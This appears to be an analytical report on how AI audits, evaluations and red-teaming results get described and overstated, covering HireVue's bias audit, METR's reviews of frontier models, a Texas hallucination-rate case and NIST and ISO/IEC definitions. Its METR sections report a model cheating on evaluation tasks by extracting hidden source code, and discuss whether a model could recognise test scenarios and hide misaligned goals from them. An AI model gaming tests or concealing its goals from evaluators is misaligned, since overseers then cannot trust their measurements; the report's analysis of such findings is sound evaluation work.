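All of these rules depend on officials who can design a test or read a report critically. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that officials told it they had difficulty finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. The GAO looked at 13 purchases by the GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The agencies didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned. FedScoop quotes the GAO's warning that they were missing opportunities to identify good contract terms, including testing requirements.

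The GAO warned that agencies might repeat one another's mistakes. It did not cite a case in which an agency bought a bad system because someone misread a certificate or a red-team report. Such misreadings may be common, but a buyer who never tests the product is unlikely to discover one.

The evidence is similar for employers that rely on a vendor's bias audit. Under New York City's law, several employers may use the same audit if it includes their data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023). Frida Polli, then chief data scientist at the vendor Harver, argued that this makes sense because a change to the vendor's algorithm affects all its clients. Pooling data also helps employers with few applicants, since an employer with 15 can't calculate a meaningful ratio alone.

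An audit that pools data from several employers can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 200 male and 200 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool advances 100 men and 100 women. At the tenth, where the jobs are different, it advances 100 men and only 50 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. Across all ten, it advances 1,000 of 2,000 men and 950 of 2,000 women, so the published ratio is 0.475 ÷ 0.5 = 0.95. The tenth employer could post this figure in good faith without knowing that women were half as likely as men to pass its own screening.

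Nobody appears to have documented an employer that discriminated because it trusted a pooled audit. Bloomberg Government described two early lawsuits over hiring software, one against an English-tutoring company and one against Workday, which makes such software, but both alleged that the software itself rejected people unfairly. Pooling would make the harm hard to document, because applicants see only the combined ratio. The employer has less excuse for missing the harm, since it can ask the vendor for its own numbers before it posts the audit.

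## When companies claim that a product was audited or tested

A buyer can ask the seller for a full report, but most people see only a sentence about it in a press release or on a website. That sentence can misrepresent the report in three ways. Suppose an assessor examined one of a company's recruitment tests and found no significant difference between men's and women's scores. If the company announces that all its tests treat men and women equally, it applies the finding to tests the assessor didn't examine. If it announces that the test was "certified", it describes the work as a stronger kind of check than it was. And if it announces that the test is free of bias, it treats the lack of a finding as proof that no problem exists, much as the vendor Sense did after its New York bias audit.

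### HireVue's bias audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and short games. About a fifth of its customers used the automated predictions in early 2021, according to Fortune (2021), while the rest had people review the videos. In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined one use of the software at HireVue's request. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers "pre-built" assessments that employers used to hire people early in their careers, for instance from college campuses. The software scored candidates in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

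ORCAA likened its audit to an extended conversation. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked these concerns and listed steps to address them.

This turned up at least one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little material, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often people reviewed the videos but doesn't on its own show whether the candidates' scores became fairer.

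ORCAA concluded that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but also wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms. ORCAA did not examine custom assessments, which can predict a candidate's sales or job performance for a particular employer. The use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which improvements the company had made.

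On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced in a press release that, according to the audit, "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In ORCAA's report, "the assessments" meant the pre-built ones it had examined, but with the company's name inserted, the sentence could be read as covering everything HireVue sold. The next sentence mentioned early-career hiring but called it "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be representative. In a blog post the same day, *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), quoted ORCAA as writing "The HireVue assessments", without brackets to show that the company's name had been added.

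Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised the announcement in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler had read ORCAA's report and didn't think it supported the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The report had not examined the most criticised products, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. Engler could not quote it to prove this, because HireVue made people agree not to share the report before they could download it. Readers of the press release had to accept the same condition to check it against the report.

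HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit. Zuloaga told The Markup, in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, that the press release had stated the audit's scope and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She said this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. If so, "representative" may have been a fair description, but it was HireVue's, not ORCAA's.

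Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered. He linked the complaints about HireVue's announcement to the lack of legal standards, and suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements. Parker also wanted a standard defining what an audit covers.

ORCAA's own wording made it easier to overstate the audit's findings. "Work as advertised" is a broad conclusion for an audit that consisted largely of interviews and reading documents, and VentureBeat found no analysis of training data or code in the report. ORCAA may have seen more than it published, since Zuloaga later told HR Brew that it had asked for several analyses of the data and models and received them all. HR Brew's article, *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, reported that HireVue had "passed"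 its audit, but ORCAA's report had no overall pass mark and described fairness work as a process of continual improvement.

HireVue and ORCAA both called ORCAA's work an audit, and Appel (2021) titled ORCAA's announcement *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, objected to the name. He told HR Brew that such work was "a consulting gig" because it lacked independent standards and certified practitioners. Two of HireVue's competitors used the word for different things. Pymetrics used it for three months of work by outside computer scientists, who analysed data and tried to attack the system, while Humanly used it for regular checks of a chatbot's vocabulary for ageist or gender-biased words.

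### The tests of GPT-4

The name for the outside testing of GPT-4 changed after OpenAI published its account of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested early versions of the model for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The ARC team that ran the tests later became METR, a separate non-profit. In GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI described ARC's access as part of its "expert red teaming efforts".

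By May 2024, METR had published a clarification because of "some confusion" about whether it was an auditor. It wrote that people should not consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it had also tested. METR didn't name anyone who had made this mistake. It called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and gave several reasons why they weren't audits:

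- **Confidentiality:** METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.
- **Effect on release:** Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the companies' decisions about releasing the models.
- **Access:** ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 to see what further training would bring out.
- **Version:** ARC never tested the final GPT-4, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the abilities ARC was looking for.

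OpenAI itself disclosed in the system card that ARC had not tested the final model or done its own fine-tuning, and that ARC would have to do both before anyone could reliably judge the risk. OpenAI's label, "red teaming", was therefore vague, but it did not overstate ARC's work. Readers overstated it when they replaced "red teaming" with "audit". Someone who heard that GPT-4 had been audited might reasonably have assumed that the auditor could have warned the public.

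METR now lists the 2023 tests among its "model evaluation reports". The same tests have therefore been called an audit, an evaluation and red teaming, although METR rejects one of those names.

### What METR could see and publish in 2026

METR now gets much more access, and it usually explains what control the companies had over its text. It calls this work "review", "evaluation" or "assessment".

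| METR's work | What METR had access to | What the companies could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4, 2023 | Early versions of the model, without fine-tuning | Keep all findings confidential |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact it or veto publication |
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning | Redact non-public information or withdraw beforehand, but not veto the report |
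| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's reasoning | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model for 10 business days, among other evidence | Edit the text, which METR then signed off |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

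The reviews are closer to an accountant's work than the GPT-4 tests were, because they start from a company's statement about itself. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. For each major claim, METR judged whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether it agreed. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues and the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

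In early 2026, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, which was a serious limitation. If companies can suppress unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, as may have happened with New York's bias audits. Anthropic did let METR announce that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a different weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to disclose non-public information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced which redactions it chose to challenge. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

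METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls the same exercise "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. The two descriptions are compatible, because even the most rigorous assessment so far could let a company leave silently. But the progress report does not mention silent exits, so it gives a more favourable impression than the original.

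METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organizations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because OpenAI could still have blocked some conclusions, METR warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

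The main measurement in that evaluation was also inconclusive. METR tried to estimate how long the software tasks that the model completes half the time would take a human. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could quote that conclusion accurately without readers learning that METR's own measurement was inconclusive.

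A claim about Claude Opus 5.5 could overstate what was tested. METR (2026) tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It is therefore accurate to say that METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before release, but not that METR confirmed the model met Anthropic's safety policy.

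In November, METR published its most detailed account yet of what it had to leave out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

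In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Headlines based on each finding would give rather different impressions.

According to its website, METR takes no payment from AI companies, which makes it more financially independent of them than ORCAA was of HireVue. But METR still depends on the companies for free access to their models.

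### When nobody found a problem

The difference between finding no problem and showing that none exists was central to the March review. Anthropic had reported that its tests found no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals that conflicted with people's wishes. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with that statement but was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the tests. If the model could have hidden them, the failure to find any is much weaker evidence that it had none.

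METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise some of the scenarios as artificial, and might then have behaved differently. It also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but its confidence rested partly on the fact that people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

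Another of Anthropic's public claims did not match the initial answers to the staff survey behind it. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic contacted the other five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

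METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies two problems with the survey. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which METR expected it to correct. More importantly, the lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so fifteen people who each thought there was a 40 per cent chance would have produced the same result. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. If Anthropic announced that "METR agrees the risk is very low", the statement would be true but would leave out METR's main criticism.

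A numerical rule can cause the same fault. According to ORCAA's report, HireVue took an impact ratio above 0.8 as "no evidence of practically significant adverse impact" on a group, provided there were at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. Suppose 350 men and 50 women take an assessment, and 175 men and 21 women pass. The pass rates are 50 and 42 per cent, so the women's ratio is 0.84 and, under HireVue's rule, there is no evidence of a problem. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.60 to 1.18. With only 50 women, the results can't show whether the assessment is fair to women or puts them at a serious disadvantage.

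### An error rate of less than one in 100,000

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled a case with Pieces Technologies over a number rather than a word. The Dallas company sells AI software that drafts summaries of patients' medical records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients.

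Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The two limits are the same, since 0.001 per cent is one in 100,000.

The attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) dates to 18 September. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied breaking the law in this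 agreement and stressed that it was not a financial settlement. The agreement therefore doesn't establish whether the advertised rate was true.

If Texas was right, the advertised rate was wrong, which is a more basic fault than stretching a true finding. Even if Pieces was right and the rate was accurate, hospitals could have mistaken it for the rate of all errors, when it covered only "severe" or "critical" hallucinations.

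The advertised figure alone also doesn't show whether Pieces was counting severe hallucinations per summary or per factual statement. A per-summary rate would mean fewer than 54 in 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per statement, there could be almost 2,160, assuming each summary contained 40 statements.

The settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose the definitions of the metrics it uses in advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye adds that the company may instead have a third-party auditor substantiate its claims. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

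The value of the auditor option depends on what the auditor does. Interviews and document reviews like ORCAA's could reveal that doctors worry about a particular kind of mistake, but they could not establish a rate of one in 100,000. If that rate is per summary, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support it with 95 per cent confidence. Finding none in 3,000 summaries would only support a rate below about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher than the rate Pieces advertised.

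## Official attempts to fix the definitions

After the dispute over HireVue's audit, the company's chief executive asked for a standard that would define what an audit covers. Governments and standards bodies have since begun to define terms for checking AI, but they have focused on testing, evaluation and red teaming rather than audits. Most of their documents are still drafts, and their definitions conflict on basic points, such as whether testing is a form of evaluation or an evaluation is one part of a testing run.

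### NIST's outline

In March 2025, NIST announced a project called Zero Drafts to speed up the writing of AI standards. NIST collects suggestions from the public, writes a detailed draft, and hands it to the private-sector committees that develop voluntary standards. One of the first two topics was testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's July 2025 outline on this topic, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, arranges the four terms in a hierarchy.

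| Term | Place in the hierarchy | Meaning | One of NIST's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The broadest term | Determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of characteristics or criteria, by a documented method | An organisation compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs |
| Verification | An evaluation with a particular goal | Checking that a system meets its specification | A software provider seeks confirmation that its AI system meets the client's specifications |
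| Validation | An evaluation with a particular goal | Checking that a system meets the requirements of its intended use | A buyer checks that an AI system meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation among many | Measuring stated characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | A system gets a score for its answers to a fixed dataset |

NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000 and based the one for testing on ISO/IEC's conformity vocabulary, so its main contribution is the hierarchy. Suppose a water company buys a chatbot to answer questions about bills. The supplier verifies the chatbot by checking that it replies within three seconds, as the contract requires. The water company validates it by finding out whether customers who can't pay their bills learn about the hardship fund. Either could use testing, for instance by sending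 the chatbot 1,000 stored questions and counting the correct replies. The water company could also interview customers, which would be evaluation but probably not testing.

According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's requirements. A supplier that knows nothing about the water company's customers can therefore verify the chatbot but can't validate it. NIST also accepts that some requirements are too vague to verify, and that evaluators may never fully settle heavily debated matters, such as some questions of ethics. Under this scheme, any claim that a product has been "verified as ethical" is suspect.

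The scheme doesn't fit every existing usage. NIST gives an example of evaluation in which conformity assessors "evaluate whether an AI system conforms to a standard". But under ISO/IEC 17065, the people who evaluate a product only establish the facts, and others decide whether to certify it.

NIST's outline doesn't propose a definition of "red teaming", although NIST wants the standard to avoid the conflicts between different uses of the term, both within AI and with other fields. NIST promises to define only the four terms in the table and the validity and reliability of an evaluation method, which leaves out "audit" as well. It leaves the names of specific methods for later. By NIST's definitions, a red team that changes its attacks in response to what it sees could be doing evaluation but not testing, because it isn't following a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

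### Objections from Hugging Face and the Frontier Model Forum

In its comments on the outline, the model-hosting company Hugging Face told NIST that AI evaluation "is not limited to TEVV". It listed five other approaches: benchmarking, safety evaluations, construct-oriented measurement, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. With TEVV, these are the six traditions that Burden and colleagues identified.

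Part of this disagreement is about what "TEVV" covers. Burden and colleagues use it for a single tradition that tries to establish bounds or guarantees, while NIST uses it for the whole field, and NIST's outline already allows for benchmarks and user interviews. The objection is stronger for exploratory work. A researcher who probes a model just to see what it does may have no characteristics or criteria for the model to meet, and so may not be "evaluating" it in NIST's sense. The same could be true of the investigators in an alignment audit.

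Hugging Face also asked NIST to separate AI evaluation more clearly from software testing, which it described as checking predictable outputs against a specification. Spring and Bawa, however, had argued in their work for CISA that AI testing belongs within software testing. Hugging Face also wanted the standard to name contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, as a threat to validity. A test can meet NIST's definition without being valid, since a model that had memorised the answers to a benchmark could score 100 per cent.

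The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, wanted NIST to make three further distinctions. The first was between models and systems, since companies add safeguards to a model before they release a product. NIST's outline illustrates why this matters with an organisation that defines "system security" as the security of the model alone and so overlooks the infrastructure around it.

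The Forum also wanted NIST to distinguish the testing that developers do while building a system from testing for conformity assessment. The two use overlapping methods for different goals. A developer who tests a new version every night wants to find faults quickly, even if some of the alarms are false. A certifier has to reach a result that it can defend to the maker, the buyer and its own accreditation body. If both report only that the product was "tested", a buyer can't tell which kind of testing was done.

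The Forum also asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It gave the contrasting example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Writing requirements for that program is relatively straightforward because its inputs and outputs are narrow, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. This is a sound reason for separate guidance. However, the Forum suggested basing the guidance on practices like those in its own technical reports, which its member companies helped to write. These companies have extensive experience with such models, but they would also benefit from a standard that endorsed what they already do.

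### No full draft yet

NIST planned to turn the outline into a full draft, revise it after more comments, and submit it to the committee that represents the United States on SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI. SC 42 could accept or refuse it. On 30 July 2026, NIST's web page for the project still listed the TEVV topic as a "draft outline". The other topic, public documentation of models and datasets, had a full draft, which was the first document the project had released, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). Dunietz, who leads the project, said in his slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST was working on text based on its outlines and the comments.

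So ISO/IEC had no NIST draft on TEVV to consider by then. If it does receive one, the definitions may change again, because NIST expects to have no more influence over the final standard than an ordinary contributor.

In August 2026, NIST published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment. NIST had proposed definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification a year earlier, but the first thing it asked the public to comment on was how to define and use these terms.

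### ISO/IEC's series on testing AI

ISO/IEC has meanwhile been writing its own series on testing AI, numbered 42119. The four most relevant parts are technical specifications, which ISO/IEC uses when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard.

| Part | Subject | Stage by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, registered in February 2026 |
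| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project, registered in April 2025 |
| 8 | Quality assessment of systems that generate text from prompts | Approved project, with a working group's draft |

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. ISO/IEC (2025) describes the approach as risk-based, meaning that testers first consider what could go wrong and then choose suitable techniques. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, calls Part 2 an overview that more specialised guidance can build on. SGS would benefit if companies adopted the series, and its announcement isn't evidence that they have.

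The work has been slow. An ISO/IEC project on testing AI systems was under way by January 2022, almost four years before Part 2 appeared. Part 3 began under another number in July 2022, according to ISO/IEC's earlier listing. The final draft of Part 3 went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO/IEC's second final draft followed in February.

Part 3 also arranges the terms differently from NIST. It treats evaluation as one approach to verification and validation, whereas NIST treats verification and validation as two types of evaluation. ISO/IEC (2026) gives Part 3's scope as verification and validation analysis "including formal methods, simulation and evaluation" (formal methods are mathematical proofs about how a program behaves). A tester could work under either scheme, but if NIST submits its draft to SC 42, the subcommittee will have to choose between them or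 explain how they fit together.

Part 7 is the most direct attempt to settle what red teaming means. ISO/IEC plans for it to include definitions and to explain how to choose risks and objectives, plan and carry out the work, and report it. It is meant to apply to all types of AI system and to follow the software-testing standards "as appropriate". A joint working group of ISO/IEC's AI and software-engineering subcommittees is responsible for it, so software testers will have a say in the result, much as Spring and Bawa wanted.

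Part 8 covers products such as chatbots and summarisers. The proposal for it, sent to ISO/IEC members for comment, treats red teaming as one method of assessing quality, and counts safety as part of quality. It restricts red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes penetration testing, data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model inversion (working out training data from a model's behaviour). The reason given is that governments and companies mostly red team with prompts today.

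That is a fair description of current practice, but a poor reason to exclude everything else. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* pointed out that attackers don't restrict themselves to prompts. The restriction would do less harm if Part 7, which Part 8 is supposed to build on, covered the other attacks. Even then, a supplier could advertise that its chatbot was "red teamed in line with ISO/IEC 42119", and a buyer would need to ask which part the supplier meant.

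The proposal also says that Part 8 won't set numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. This is sensible, since 50 well-chosen prompts may reveal more than 50,000 similar ones. But two suppliers could then follow the same specification with very different amounts of effort, and a buyer would learn little about that effort from the specification's name alone.

### Where the documents put red teaming

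NIST drew the boundaries differently in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot's report (NIST, 2025) describes three "testing levels". In model testing, an application receives a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they might in real life.

The applications had harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. One discussed television series and was supposed to avoid spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information. Red teamers succeeded if they got it to give away an ending or to withhold information it was allowed to share. The other two applications planned meals and travel. NIST scored each application from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the output was invalid or unreliable.

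| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each row is the highest of the three, and each testing level produced the highest score once. Red teaming alone would have given the meal planner a risk score of 3.39 instead of 6.30. The pilot was small, and model testing of the meal planner used only eight prompts, so these figures don't show which level is generally best. NIST also warns against comparing different applications' scores. But the pilot does show that "tested" is too vague when one programme uses it for three activities.

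NIST's guidance on benchmarks avoids the problem by covering only one type of evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2026. The draft concentrates on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to give more weight to reliability, since accuracy alone is not enough. CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later, and in November it published a draft on how much AI helps people carry out tasks, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

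The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The document explicitly excludes "red-team testing", even when software does it, along with propensity evaluations, studies of uplift and the interpretation of results. It still treats red teaming as a kind of evaluation, since it lists red teaming among the "evaluations" that it leaves out and that the network may cover in future.

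The 2023 executive order that defined AI red teaming is no longer in force, but NIST's security glossary still defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in almost the same words. Under that definition, nearly any organised search for flaws in an AI system would count as red teaming.

The table applies four of these definitions to some typical exercises. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and none of the bodies has ruled on these cases.

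| Exercise | NIST's security glossary | ARIA pilot | Proposal for ISO/IEC Part 8 | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People vary their prompts to make a chatbot break its rules | Red teaming | Red teaming | Red teaming | Red teaming |
| An AI model invents and varies the hostile prompts | Red teaming | Not red teaming, because the testers aren't human | Red teaming | Red teaming |
| Software sends a fixed list of hostile prompts and counts refusals | Probably red teaming | Model testing | Probably benchmarking | Red teaming |
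| Specialists tamper with the training data | Probably red teaming | Not red teaming | Not red teaming | Probably red teaming |

All four definitions agree only that people who vary their prompts are red teaming. Running a fixed list of prompts causes the most confusion, because it could appear as red teaming in one report and as benchmarking in another. The freedom to choose prompts separates the two better than the distinction in the proposal for Part 8, which says that benchmarking, unlike red teaming, implies a target or criteria set in advance. ARIA's red teamers also had criteria set in advance, since NIST had specified what each application could and couldn't reveal, but unlike the model testers, they could choose their own prompts. The same freedom was also the better distinction for Gray Swan's fixed sets of attacks.

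### Evaluations within tests, and tests within evaluations

The official documents also use "evaluation" for activities of different sizes. In NIST's outline, an evaluation can be a large project that combines interviews, tests and other methods. In NAAIMES's best-practice document, an evaluation is a set of tasks for a model, and several evaluations make up a "testing run". According to a footnote in that document, other people often call one set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation".

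Suppose a hospital's contract requires a supplier to obtain "at least ten independent evaluations" of its software. An outside laboratory runs 12 sets of multiple-choice questions in one afternoon. Under the NAAIMES definition, the supplier has 12 evaluations and has met the requirement. Under the usage in the footnote, it has one evaluation made up of 12 benchmarks, and has broken the contract. The hospital could avoid the dispute by listing the question sets it wants instead of using the word "evaluation".

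NIST's documents also define "validity" in different ways. In the outline, it is a quality of the method, so a benchmark has low validity if it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. In the ARIA report, it is the degree to which an application's output meets the requirements of its intended use. A test could therefore have high validity in the first sense and show that an application has low validity in the second. ARIA's glossary states that its definitions apply only within that report, but someone who sees only a score won't see that notice.

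### Earlier glossaries

These bodies had earlier work to draw on. NIST prepared a draft paper, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation*, for a workshop in June 2021. ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary for AI, followed in 2022. In 2023, NIST published a glossary of trustworthy AI, and the European Union and the United States published a joint list of AI terms.

ISO/IEC 22989 has been useful to other standards writers. Part 3 of the testing series relies on its description of an AI system's life cycle, and the proposal for Part 8 takes its general terms from the standard. Evidence that people use the NIST glossary or the EU–US list is much harder to find. The NAAIMES document's bibliography lists neither, although both the European Union and the United States belong to the network. It doesn't list any ISO/IEC standard either. People may still use the lists without citing them,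 but ten governments writing jointly about AI evaluation seem to be the kind of readers a shared vocabulary was meant for.

### When "AI" became "SI"

In September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. NIST's November drafts use the new term, while ISO/IEC's standards still use "artificial intelligence".

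One of those drafts, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks on "SI systems" and is meant to provide a common language for discussing them. It covers machine learning in general, so an "SI system" could be a spam filter. A foreign buyer who read that a supplier had tested the security of its "SI system" might imagine something far more powerful. The term creates new confusion and makes NIST's aim of matching ISO/IEC's definitions harder to achieve.

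The taxonomy could still help readers of red-team reports, regardless of what it calls the systems. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If a report says the team tried data poisoning with no knowledge of the model's design, readers learn what it attempted, even without an agreed definition of red teaming.

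### Coverage, agreement and use

None of these documents is legally binding on its own, but a law or contract could make one binding by referring to it. The EU's AI Act already leaves much of the detail of its requirements to technical standards. The documents differ in how much they cover, how well they agree with each other and whether anyone uses them.

| Document | Coverage | Agreement with the others | Evidence of use |
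|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's outline | Four broad terms, with red teaming and audits left undefined | Conflicts with NAAIMES and ISO/IEC Part 3 over "evaluation" | Comments from industry, but no full draft by July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 2 | Testing of all AI systems, in general terms | Follows existing software-testing standards | A certifier promotes it |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Parts 3, 7 and 8 | Verification, validation and red teaming | Parts 7 and 8 differ in scope | None yet, as they are unfinished |
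| ARIA report | Three kinds of testing | Restricts red teaming to human testers | NIST's own pilot |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Largely consistent with NAAIMES on method | NAAIMES built on the draft |
| NAAIMES document | Automated evaluations | Uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks | None documented so far |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | General AI vocabulary | Shared by other ISO/IEC standards | Other ISO/IEC standards rely on it |

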